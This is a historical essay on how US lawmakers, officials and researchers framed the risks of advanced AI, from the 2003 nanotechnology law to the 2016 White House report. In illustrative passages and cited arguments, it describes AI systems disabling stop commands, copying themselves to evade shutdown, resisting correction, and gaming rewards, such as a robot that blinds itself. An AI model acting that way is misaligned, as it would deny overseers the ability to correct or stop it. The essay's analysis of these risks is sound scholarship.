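# How policymakers framed and discussed the risks of advanced AI, from the first warnings to party politics

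## What counts as advanced AI risk, and what it means to frame it

Advanced AI means existing or expected artificial intelligence systems that match or exceed people across many tasks. The risks that policymakers discuss under this heading range from fraud to mass unemployment, but the subject's history centers on the possibility that people will build machines more capable than themselves and then fail to control them. The worry is about as old as the computer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, all early figures in computing. Governments took it up late. The US Congress touched on it in a nanotechnology law of 2003, and by December 2026 politicians in Washington were arguing about it openly. Officials and experts have used a handful of terms for this risk, often in different senses.

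### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. A 2016 White House report described "General AI" in similar terms. A single such system could do a small firm's accounts, learn an unfamiliar board game and draft a legal appeal, each about as well as a competent adult. A program that can only play chess is not AGI, even if it beats the world champion. Researchers disagree about exactly where to draw the line. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and scores AI systems against that standard from 0% to 100%, using tests like those psychologists give people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human thinking is not general in any meaningful way, so comparing AI with humans cannot measure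 generality.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly all fields, from medical research to military planning. Lawmakers have defined it to include less capable systems. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill counts a system as superintelligent if it can match human performance across most domains, can work on its own for long stretches, and might be able to modify itself in ways that escape oversight. In their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar include any system that can match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Many researchers would call a system that only matches people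 AGI, so a ban on superintelligence may cover systems much weaker than what philosophers mean by the word.

Good set out the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Suppose a machine far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine can design a better machine than people can. That machine can design a better one still, and capability rises very fast. (Older documents often call this the singularity.) For example, an AI company's current model might take a year to design its successor, which might take three months to design the next model, which might take three weeks to design the one after that. The speed-up continues only if the machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find, and Good's argument gives no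 reason to think they will. Bengio and colleagues leave the question open, saying that shortages of data or energy could slow progress before 2030 and that AI's own contribution to AI research could speed it up dramatically.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, a company tries to shut down a faulty AI agent that runs its servers, but the agent has copied itself to rented machines in several countries and the company cannot find all the copies. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which uses nearly the same wording: "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues also require that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has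 no such severity test and requires only that a system "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". Under that wording, a customer-service chatbot that issues an unauthorised refund would count as a loss-of-control scenario.

The term also covers two different processes. AI systems might actively undermine the people in charge of them, or people might hand over one decision after another until they cannot take them back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both, while Bengio and colleagues confine their chapter on loss of control to the active kind. California and the EU already use the term in their rules, yet *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that there is no common definition people could act on. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that much of the literature leaves "control" itself undefined.

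Experts also disagree about how likely any of this is. Bengio and colleagues cite some who find the scenarios implausible and others who consider human extinction a plausible outcome. The October 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates the plausibility as weak but still recommends that governments keep monitoring the risk.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of "the permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for a desirable future. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) adopts this definition. A clear example would be an AI system that designed and released a virus that killed everyone. A 2022 US law limits the term to outcomes that would result in human extinction, as The Honest Broker reported in *Global Existential Risks* (2024). A world in which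 everybody lived on under machines that nobody could ever remove from power would therefore be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, but would at most fall under a separate category in the US law, global catastrophic risk.

Present harms are those AI already causes, such as discrimination, privacy violations, fraud and job loss. For example, a scammer might clone a young man's voice and persuade his grandmother to send bail money. Bengio and colleagues regard scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images as well documented, although there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

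### One finding, four statements

Two officials can accept the same facts about advanced AI and leave their listeners with opposite impressions. In *Framing* (1993), the political scientist Robert Entman gave the standard account of how this happens. To frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, who deserves blame and what should be done about it. His best evidence is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain; the other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. 72% chose the certain option. When the experimenters described that same option as one in which 400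 people would die, 22% chose it.

Suppose a government laboratory gives an AI system a long task and orders it to stop halfway through. In some trials, the system disables the stop command and keeps working. Ministers in four countries announce the result.

A minister who regards it as science fiction might say, "We have all seen this film. A computer program did something odd in a laboratory, and some people have let their imaginations run away with them. This government deals with real problems." Because this framing treats the risk as fictional, it calls for no policy, except perhaps a campaign to calm the public.

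The minister can also describe the same trials as showing an ordinary engineering problem: "The test found a fault in how this system handles a stop command. Engineers find faults in aircraft and medical devices all the time, and they fix them. We will pay for the research and publish a standard." This framing leads naturally to research funding, testing and a role for existing regulators. The minister assumes that the methods that made aircraft safe will also work for AI.

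Framed as a matter of national competition, the fault becomes a reason to hurry: "Our scientists caught this first. Our rivals are building the same systems and will not stop to look for it. The country that leads in AI will decide how safe AI is, and we intend to lead." This framing supports subsidies, export controls and military adoption, and it makes any rule that slows domestic companies look like help for rivals.

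The fourth minister sees a threat to humanity: "A machine has resisted the people in charge of it. This time they could cut the power. With a more capable machine they may not be able to, and then everyone alive will bear the consequences." This framing leads far more easily to licences, limits on development, a pause and treaties than to a technical standard.

None of the four has misreported the test, but they differ over what went wrong: public alarm, a defective component, a rival's recklessness or the machine itself. The remedy follows from that choice. Officials can also combine the frames, for instance by calling loss of control a real danger and concluding that their own country should develop advanced AI first.

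The imaginary finding resembles real ones from experiments in which models resisted shutdown. Thorstad argues that these experiments support fears of catastrophe much less than those who cite them suppose. Whether a frame fits the evidence is a separate question from whether it persuades people. For a given claim, "science fiction" could turn out to be the right description rather than "threat to humanity".

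Outside government, the frames are part of wider world views. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a foundational text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity, wants an international effort to halt or strictly regulate development. The investor Marc Andreessen treats regulation as a threat to growth and links people who urge caution with Frankenstein and *Terminator*, an example of the science-fiction frame. The Distributed AI Research Institute puts present harms first and wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. One text per camp is a small sample, but the comparison shows that people can put present harms first without wanting AI left alone.

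### Attention, conflict and party lines

Entman uses "salience" for how noticeable a piece of information is within a text. Political scientists also use it for how much attention the public and politicians give an issue, which is the sense that matters for a history of policy. An issue can be salient without any conflict, as a solar eclipse is for a day or two. Politicisation is the process by which an issue becomes a subject of open political conflict. Partisan polarisation is narrower and means that opinions on the issue divide along party lines, as American opinion on climate change has.

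In the year or so after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, AI was salient and politicised, but there was little sign of party sorting. In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) adopt a three-part test, under which an issue is politicised when it gains attention, the argument spreads beyond experts, and opinions move apart. They think AI passed. They describe the opposing sides as enthusiasts, "catastrophists" who fear uncontrollable systems, and critics who point to current effects, none of which is a political party.

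They read 31 texts by technology commentators and did not study voters or legislators. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill provides a little evidence about legislators. Senator Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), presented the bill as a joint effort to protect national security, civil liberties and workers. They are only two senators, but the bill shows that a Republican and a Democrat could still put their names to a text about scheming machines nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. Anyone who blames early word choices for a later party split has to explain why the two could still cooperate so long afterwards.

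### What a document can prove

Although a law is firm evidence of what a majority would vote for, it is weak evidence of what those legislators believed. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual US defence act, ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee on AI that might "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The section defines "innovation ecosystem" but not artificial general intelligence. Most legislators were voting on an entire defence budget when they passed it.

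Drafts can be more revealing because readers can compare versions. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds proposed the same kind of committee in *S. 2604* (2025), with the same deadline, under the name "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". By December the House and Senate negotiators' text used "Artificial Intelligence Futures" instead, though DefenseScoop kept the old term in its headline, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). The drafts don show who changed the name or why. Someone may have found "AGI" embarrassing, or may have wanted a title that fit a wider remit. The term still appears four times in the committee's duties, which suggests that nobody was trying to remove it altogether.

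Hearing records establish who was invited, who asked what, and on which day. Witnesses sometimes go beyond their prepared text under questioning, although committee members also ask questions for publicity. Speeches are good evidence of what an official wanted a particular audience to hear, but not of what the official privately believed. Memoirs may be the only source for a motive, but they are written with hindsight.

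Commissioned reports are easy to misread as government policy. Bengio and colleagues wrote theirs with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. In a disclaimer, they say the text does not necessarily represent the views of any of those governments, or even of the individual writers, and they make no policy recommendations. Such a report does show that officials had access to the material, and what its commissioners and writers chose to cover. The 2026 edition leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 edition covered, and the writers explain why.

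Most omissions from a frame are not announced. Entman holds that what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes, and he describes how an omission can perpetuate itself. Before the Gulf War of 1991, American elites tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. The press therefore treated negotiation as outside the story, few people took up the idea, and politicians felt no pressure to discuss it.

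An official's silence about a risk is hard for historians to interpret because it can have many causes. An official who never mentioned loss of control may not have heard of it, or may have thought it was nonsense, real but fifty years away, or real but too risky to discuss publicly. Only the last is avoidance, but the written record looks the same in every case. Silence is more informative when people with the same remit were discussing the risk at the time, but it is still not conclusive.

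Deleted text is better evidence. If a warning appears in one draft but not the next, the drafters knew of the idea, so ignorance can't explain the omission, though a lack of space or an honest change of mind still could. A dated email, memo or published guide to talking with officials that advised people at the time to stay quiet is direct evidence of motive, but it can't show how many people followed the advice. Later testimony can connect a deletion to a motive, when someone who was there explains why a passage was cut. But experts who kept quiet about a danger that others now take seriously have reasons to remember their silence as strategy, and their critics have reasons to remember it as cowardice or calculation. Such recollections are most trustworthy when they agree with a document written before anyone knew how the argument would turn out.

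## Superhuman machines in the nanotechnology debate and the first expert panel, 2000 to 2009

Superhuman AI entered US law in 2003 as a side issue in a bill about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. The pairing made more sense then than it does now, because futurists such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected molecular machines to provide the computing power for AI and a way to scan a living brain in enough detail to copy it.

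Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, set off the public argument in April 2000 with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in *Wired* magazine. He wrote that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were threatening to make humans "an endangered species". According to *Contradictory intent?* (Fisher and Mahajan, 2006), Joy warned that machines might become more intelligent than people, or that tiny robots might copy themselves without limit and out-compete people for natural resources, a scenario known as grey goo. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work. In November 2002 the novelist Michael Crichton brought similar fears to a wider public with *Prey*, in which swarms of intelligent nanorobots threaten humanity.

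Five months later the House Science Committee held a hearing on how nanotechnology might affect society. The hearing's background paper, printed with the transcript in *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), mentioned both Joy and Crichton and noted that many experts considered Joy's forecasts "better suited to the realm of science fiction". The committee had this paper before anyone testified, but it still discussed superhuman intelligence.

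### The hearing of 9 April 2003

Of the four people who testified, only Kurzweil was known for work in AI. Vicki Colvin, a chemist, ran a centre at Rice University that studied how nanomaterials behave in the body and the environment. Langdon Winner was a political theorist who wrote about technology. Christine Peterson was president of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promoted advanced nanotechnology and had drafted safety rules for it.

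Kurzweil expected computing power per dollar to keep growing exponentially, as it had through several generations of hardware. On that basis, he predicted in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003) that nonbiological intelligence would "vastly exceed biological intelligence well before the middle of this century". He did not present this as a threat. He considered the new intelligence human because it would grow out of human civilisation and merge with human brains.

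He took the dangers of self-replicating machines more seriously, but rejected Joy's remedy. He argued that nanotechnology was advancing on hundreds of fronts, so stopping it would mean stopping nearly all technology, which would take a totalitarian state. He also argued that a ban would drive the work underground. He cited computer viruses as a precedent, since they copy themselves and do real damage, but defenders have kept them to a nuisance. Winner objected that computer viruses stay inside computers, while the products of nanotechnology would enter human bodies and the biosphere. Winner wanted researchers to avoid experiments whose effects nobody could reverse.

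Colvin thought the discussion was premature. The government's list of technical goals for nanotechnology did not include self-replicating robots, and most academic researchers saw serious problems with the idea. She wanted the money spent on studying whether nanoparticles already in cosmetics were harming people.

Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, then moved the conversation from tiny robots to intelligence, which he called "the most explosive thing in the universe". He asked each witness how many years it would take for any branch of nanotechnology to produce an intelligence beyond that of any known human, and advised them to pick a number too large for anyone to hold them to. Kurzweil said 26 and Colvin said 45. Peterson said 25 to 30, and added that she was surprised to hear the question in Congress. Winner answered, "Actually, I hope never." He predicted that the public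 would be profoundly distressed to learn that scientists were working towards a successor species, and he asked why taxpayers should fund it.

Kurzweil's 26-year forecast runs to 2029. His date has held up much better than the method he predicted, since the AI systems of 2026 did not come from nanorobots mapping the brain.

The sharpest exchange was over Winner's proposal for panels of ordinary citizens, chosen much as courts choose juries, who would hear experts and write advice. Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican who chaired the space subcommittee, asked whether everyone was assuming that "the nuts aren't going to be the ones on the panel". He warned that such panels would give "a forum to the very nuts" whom scientists were already struggling against in Europe. Kurzweil replied that a panel and plenty of public argument might be better than the complete breakdown Europe had seen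 over genetically modified food.

By "nuts," Rohrabacher meant European campaigners against genetically modified crops, not people who feared superhuman machines. He was also complaining about sociologists and bureaucracy. A few minutes later, Sherman teased him for the word and said it was good to have such people talking to scientists early.

Genetically modified crops came up repeatedly that morning. Several witnesses and members believed that scientists had lost the European public's support by ignoring its worries, and they wanted nanotechnology to avoid the same fate. Enthusiasts therefore had a reason to support research on ethics and public debate, but they also saw public alarm as one of the hazards. Peterson argued that if law-abiding countries held back, others would take the lead, so failing to develop the technology "would amount to unilateral disarmament". Speakers were thus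 already using three of the frames that later dominated AI policy (science fiction, a problem for research to manage, and national competition), alongside Winner's fear for the human species.

### From an amendment to a law

Three weeks later, on 1 May 2003, the committee went through the nanotechnology bill line by line and gave Sherman part of what he wanted. It accepted two of his amendments by voice vote, according to its report, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003). One added "the possible development of nonhuman intelligence" to the concerns that government-funded research had to address. The other required a study of safety standards, covering self-replicating machines and the use of nanotechnology in developing AI.

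The committee rejected a proposal by Sherman and Chris Bell, a Texas Democrat, to reserve at least 5% of the nanotechnology budget for research on social and ethical questions. The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003) gives the same share for the Human Genome Project. Members also rejected an amendment for citizens' panels. Both were voice votes, so there is no count by party. On 7 May the parties argued over details in the full House, which debated two versions of the panels idea and adopted the Republican one, as Winner reported in *Citizens panels and the nanotechnology bill in Congress* (2003).

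In its report, the committee went further than the amendment and asked for work on technologies that might create "entities with intelligence surpassing that of the average human today". But on the House floor, Ralph Hall of Texas, the committee's senior Democrat, said some concerns seemed "more in the realm of science fiction" and contrasted them with the "very real issues" of nanoparticles in the body (*Congressional Record*, 2003).

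The final text that the House took up in November used a more specific phrase than "nonhuman intelligence". The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), Public Law 108-153, requires the government's programme to consider ethical, legal and environmental concerns, including the use of nanotechnology "in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Sherman's amendment is the most likely origin of the clause. Fisher and Mahajan connect the concern to Joy's essay.

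President George W. Bush signed the Act on 3 December 2003. It gave officials several duties that touched on the clause:

- Agencies had to set up a research programme on societal concerns, publish the results widely, and make federally funded nanotechnology centres work on such concerns.
- They had to hold regular public discussions, for which the Act suggested citizens' panels among other methods.
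- Each year, the council overseeing the programme had to tell Congress how much it was spending on all this.
- An advisory panel had to judge whether the programme was dealing with the concerns adequately.
- The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, had to review the programme every three years. With the first review it had to study whether responsible development needed new standards or guidelines, with AI as one of six listed topics.

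These duties were weaker than they look. Congress authorised about $3.7 billion over four years but reserved none of it for the question of superhuman AI. Officials had to ensure that the concern was "considered", which they could do without changing any project. It was also unclear which AI the clause covered. Read narrowly, it applied only to AI built with molecular machinery. But Kurzweil had told the committee that ordinary electronics already counted as nanotechnology under one common definition, which included any device with key features smaller than 100 nanometres. Under that definition, the clause covered almost any future AI.

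Fisher and Mahajan see a deeper conflict in the Act. In the same list of programme activities, Congress told agencies to secure American leadership and speed products to market, and also to let social concerns influence research as it happens. An agency that took the second instruction seriously might have to slow down, and Congress did not explain which instruction should take priority.

Some of the work the law called for went ahead. The National Science Foundation funded university centres on nanotechnology and society from 2005, and the National Research Council published its first review, *A Matter of Size*, in 2006. Neither shows that officials gave superhuman AI much thought. The order for the study remains in the U.S. Code, perhaps because nobody has objected to it or noticed it. When Congress amended that section in 2017, it changed "triennial" to "quadrennial" throughout and left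 the AI item alone, so the law still calls for a one-time study as part of the first review.

Congressional staff also discussed the subject calmly. In March 2007 the Joint Economic Committee, which studies the economy for both chambers, published a staff study called *Nanotechnology: The Future Is Coming Sooner Than You Think*. After describing the expected stages of nanotechnology up to 2020, the study discussed the singularity, which it placed in 2020 or later. It described the singularity as the point at which an exponential curve begins to rise almost infinitely fast. This is a mathematical mistake, because a quantity that doubles every two years keeps doubling every two years, and its curve has no point at which growth takes off. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on such a point, because in his version the machines change the rate of progress.

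### Sherman on intelligence and ambition

Sherman set out his views in a speech to a healthcare technology conference on 10 December 2007, published as *Engineered Intelligence*. The surviving text is marked as updated in October 2013, and one of its footnotes cites a journal issue from spring 2008, so not all of its wording can date from 2007. Sherman had already voiced its main ideas by May 2003, when The Hill quoted him comparing the technology with nuclear weapons and wondering whether anyone could build a computer that was "self-aware and ambitious".

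In the speech he called engineered intelligence more explosive than the spread of nuclear weapons. He said that the last time a higher intelligence appeared on Earth was when our ancestors met the Neanderthals, and "It did not work out so well for the Neanderthals." Computer engineers and genetic engineers, he said, were both working towards minds beyond the human level, and more intelligent computers would help people design still more intelligent ones.

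The comparison with nuclear weapons was mainly about warning time. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939, and six years later the United States used the bomb. People saw the destruction first and the benefits, such as nuclear medicine, afterwards. Sherman expected the benefits of engineered intelligence to come first and gradually, which would give society decades to prepare but little reason to do so. He feared that philosophers, ethicists and the public would ignore the problems until they arrived.

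Sherman distinguished intelligence from ambition, by which he meant an instinct to survive, together with a desire to affect the world in order to survive and usually a desire to multiply. He said his washing machine did not seem to care whether he turned it off, but his pet mouse did. Evolution had made living things ambitious, because microbes that did not try to survive died out. A computer did not evolve this way, so it might be highly intelligent without having any ambition. Sherman said he had urged DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to develop computers that were as useful as possible without self-awareness, "or at least ambition".

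Sherman's distinction is a good one, and it put him ahead of people who assumed that any clever machine would want power, but it may also have made the problem look easier than it is. A machine with no survival instinct may still resist being turned off if it has a task and can plan, because it cannot finish the task once someone has switched it off. Engineers who want a system that completes long tasks may therefore get some of what he called ambition without intending to.

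He was less careful with the evidence. The speech refers to a "consensus" among the 2003 witnesses that computers would exceed human intelligence in roughly 25 years. Two of the four had given figures close to that, one had said 45 years, and Winner had refused to name a date. Sherman's question had also not been limited to computers.

Sherman was still making the argument nearly two decades later. His office's undated summary of *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* cites the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a recent best-seller and names one of its two authors, Nate Soares, as a consultant on the bill. The bill would fund research grants and create a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for technical standards. Researchers would look for ways to detect and prevent self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation and self-replication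 in AI systems. The summary mentions the Neanderthals again and still relies on research. Sherman's office considers a pause in AI development unlikely and asks for "a few million" dollars.

The summary's claim that virtually nobody is doing this research is an overstatement, since the summary itself cites published work on AI models that deceive and plot. But the bill shows that Sherman's position had changed little since 2003. He was still asking the government to study the danger before it arrived, when many other politicians had only begun to talk about it.

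### The AAAI panel

In 2003 a congressman asked about superhuman intelligence at a public hearing, but most academic AI researchers treated the subject as a distraction. Their main American professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then the society's president, started the panel and led it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University.

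The panel had about two dozen members, nearly all established AI researchers. They included Margaret Boden, Tom Dietterich, Oren Etzioni, Barbara Grosz, David McAllester, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Manuela Veloso. In February 2009 they met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to agree on precautions for genetic engineering. The venue suggested that AI researchers might also need to take responsibility for their field before outsiders did.

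They worked in three subgroups. One examined popular fears about the long-term future, including an intelligence explosion and loss of control. Another looked at disruptions that might come sooner, such as criminal uses of AI and threats to privacy. The third considered ethical and legal questions, such as who is responsible when a machine acts on its own and how people might respond to machines that seem to have feelings.

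Horvitz and Selman published an interim report in August 2009. The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. But it supported more research on understanding and verifying how complex systems behave, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that people could study how likely one was. The subgroup on long-term fears also recommended that researchers tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explain why scientists felt comfortable.

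The scepticism was reasonable in 2009, when computers still struggled to tell what was in an ordinary photograph. The recommendation to reassure people is harder to defend, because the interim report said that a group of distinguished researchers was not worried but gave too little of their reasoning for readers to check. The researchers also had an obvious conflict of interest, since public fear could threaten their funding. That does not make them wrong, but it made explaining their reasons more important. Some of the thinking resembles that of the 2003 hearing, where people who wanted a technology to succeed worried about frightening the public.

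AAAI members who wanted to calm the public did not get that message across. In July 2009 *The New York Times* reported on the Asilomar meeting under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

Leading members of the panel soon gave the subject more attention. In 2014 Horvitz founded a study of AI at Stanford University that is meant to last a century. In its founding document he listed loss of control to superintelligent systems among the questions the study should examine, and asked what research might reduce the danger. In January 2015 Horvitz, Selman and Dietterich, by then AAAI's president, signed an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. The research agenda published with the letter quoted the 2009 interim report on both the panel's scepticism and its support for further work. AAAI made a submission to the White House in 2016.

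## The White House takes up the question and sets it aside, 2014 to 2016

Few famous people contradicted the AAAI panel when it called a large-scale loss of control unlikely in 2009, but several did in 2014. In May the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *The Independent* that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. In July Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a long academic study of how machines might surpass people and whether anyone could control them. Elon Musk, who runs the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter in August and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that building AI was like "summoning the demon". Hawking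 told the BBC in December that full AI could end the human race.

Bostrom argued that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still have almost any goal, even a trivial one such as making paperclips. Whatever its goal, the machine would have reason to resist shutdown and to gather resources, which help with nearly any task, even if it never became angry or self-aware. A superintelligence with a slightly wrong goal might behave well until it was strong enough to resist correction, so people might get only one attempt at building it safely. The argument depends on the assumptions that the machine pursues its goal relentlessly and that nobody catches the fault in time. In 2014 nobody had built anything that could test either assumption.

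Russell was harder for AI researchers to dismiss because he had co-written the field's standard textbook. He argued that researchers had spent decades building machines to achieve whatever objective people gave them, but that nobody knew how to write down an objective that included everything people care about. For example, a hospital might tell an AI system to shorten its waiting list, and the system might do so by making appointments harder to request.

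Other leading researchers disagreed. In January 2015 Eric Horvitz, who had set up the AAAI panel, told the BBC that he did not think people would lose control of AI, although he had just founded a century-long study that would examine the question.

### The consultation

In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, announced a series of public workshops on AI. It held five between 24 May and 7 July, in Seattle, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh, New York and Washington, D.C. More than 2,000 people came to discuss the law, AI for social good, new applications, safety and control, and the economy. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government, described the process and presented officials' conclusions in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), published on 12 October.

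The workshop on safety and control took place in Pittsburgh on 28 June. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, spoke there. He was the first author of a new paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which uses a cleaning robot to illustrate five ways an AI system can go wrong. If the robot's designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its vision. It might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route across the room, or put a wet mop in an electrical socket while learning by trial and error. It cannot ask its owner about every object it might throw away, and habits it learned in a factory may be dangerous in an office.

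The robot that blinds itself satisfies its instructions in a way that defeats their purpose, which is the same fault Bostrom feared in a superintelligence. But the officials who drafted the October report summed up the problems the paper described as a matter of giving machines common sense, and did not connect those problems with their own discussion of superintelligence 25 pages earlier.

Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told the workshop that because nobody could see clearly how AI algorithms reached their results, developers should write a long list of bad outcomes and test for each one. To show what could happen without such tests, the drafters cited a photo-captioning program that had performed well in tests overall but labelled some dark-skinned faces as gorillas. They also stated the principle that a system "cannot and should not be deployed" if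 developers cannot be justifiably confident that it is safe and controllable, but they did not propose giving anyone the power to enforce it.

Alongside the workshops, the science office published a request for information in June. It closed on 22 July with 161 responses, which officials published in September.

### What the submitters wanted

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) excerpted 14 of the 161 responses in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. MIRI chose passages about safety and the long term, so the selection shows the range of opinion but not how common each view was.

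Several organisations worried more about alarm than about superintelligence. Ryan Hagemann, writing for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, said that without any quantifiable risk, officials should "refrain from framing discussions of AI in alarming terms". He thought doomsday scenarios belonged in novels and "high-school debate clubs". The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, argued that fears of rogue AI rest on the idea that machines can become sentient, and that such fears "fundamentally misunderstand what Artificial Intelligence is".

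Nate Soares of MIRI answered that objection in his submission. He wrote that researchers feared systems "may pursue their programmed goals all too well" when those goals did not match what people intended, and that this worry had little to do with films in which a machine wakes up and rebels. The Chamber had refuted an argument the researchers were not making, though Musk's talk of demons had made that mistake more likely.

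The artificial intelligence group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists, blamed the media for giving space to "celebrity non-experts". The group said that superintelligence was decades away and might never arrive. It gave a more substantial reason than Niskanen did for wanting calmer language. People who overestimate AI, it argued, may use it carelessly where it does not work, and the backlash when it disappoints them can damage research. The group objected to exaggerated optimism as well as exaggerated fear. It also had a financial interest, because its members depended on research funding.

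AAAI told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence as Bostrom described it. It asked for better communication with the public and policymakers, and said research should not suffer because of "false perceptions of threat and potential dystopian futures". But it took the problem of controlling AI seriously, and called for a separately funded discipline of AI safety engineering. It pointed out that AI systems can make decisions faster and on a larger scale than people can monitor, and suggested that the government consider limiting speed and scale in some settings so that people could still oversee the systems.

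That proposal was more restrictive than anything in the excerpt from Soares's submission, even though MIRI was one of the organisations most worried about superintelligence. In 2016, the most worried organisations did not necessarily want the most regulation. Soares wrote, "we recommend against broad regulatory interventions in this space." His reasons were that experts were very uncertain about the future of AI and that AI research could save lives in the near term. He wanted the government to fund technical work on safety and control, and later to reward developers for cooperating across companies and countries so that they would not race.

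The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, kept to research as well. It offered four topics that it described as "shovel ready":

- **Scalable oversight:** keeping a system's behaviour on track when people can check only a little of its work.
- **Interruptibility:** removing a system's incentive to resist when people try to stop it.
- **Reward hacking:** preventing a system from taking its objective so literally that it causes damage.
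- **Value learning:** working out what people want from their behaviour, even when they are not perfectly rational.

For the most part, industry sounded more anxious than academics, and the gloomiest language came from Boeing, the aircraft manufacturer. Manuel Beltran wrote that AGI "has dubious benefits and ominous consequences", and called for long-term discussion of whether it was ethical to pursue it at all. He also worried that people might copy human brains in software, which would let the richest and most powerful multiply their influence. He discussed teaching an AGI to "like" humanity as one remedy, and thought that collecting the training data would eventually overshadow all other activity.

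Academic AI researchers also gave their view that September, in the first report of AI100, the study Horvitz had founded. Its panel, led by the computer scientist Peter Stone, looked at how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030. It found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", because nobody had built machines with long-term goals of their own or was likely to soon. It also advised against regulating AI as a whole, since the risks differ so much between fields such as driving and medicine. The finding about imminent threats did not contradict Bostrom, who had not claimed that the threat was imminent, although readers could easily take it as an answer to him.

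### The reasoning of the October report

Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, and Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology co-chaired the group of officials who wrote the report. It covers superintelligence in about a page.

Decades of attempts to broaden narrow AI, which does a single kind of task, into General AI had made little headway. The council's technology committee accepted the consensus among private-sector experts that General AI was at least decades away. The cover letter was more precise, describing AI at or above the human level as "very unlikely" within 20 years, or before late 2036.

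The officials' own evidence did not support so much confidence. They cited a survey by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller in which half of the respondents thought human-level AI at least 50% likely by 2040. Those respondents would probably not have called it "very unlikely" by 2036. The officials had some grounds for discounting the survey, which was small and included people who had attended conferences on AGI. But they also mentioned a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. They used such findings to warn readers about excessive optimism, though their own prediction that human-level AI was very unlikely within 20 years was just as much a long-range forecast.

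They then described the danger that an intelligence explosion would produce machines humans could not understand or control. If those machines controlled critical systems, humans might be "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". They added in a footnote that such an explosion was far from certain and perhaps impossible, and that machine intelligence might instead keep increasing gradually after passing the human level.

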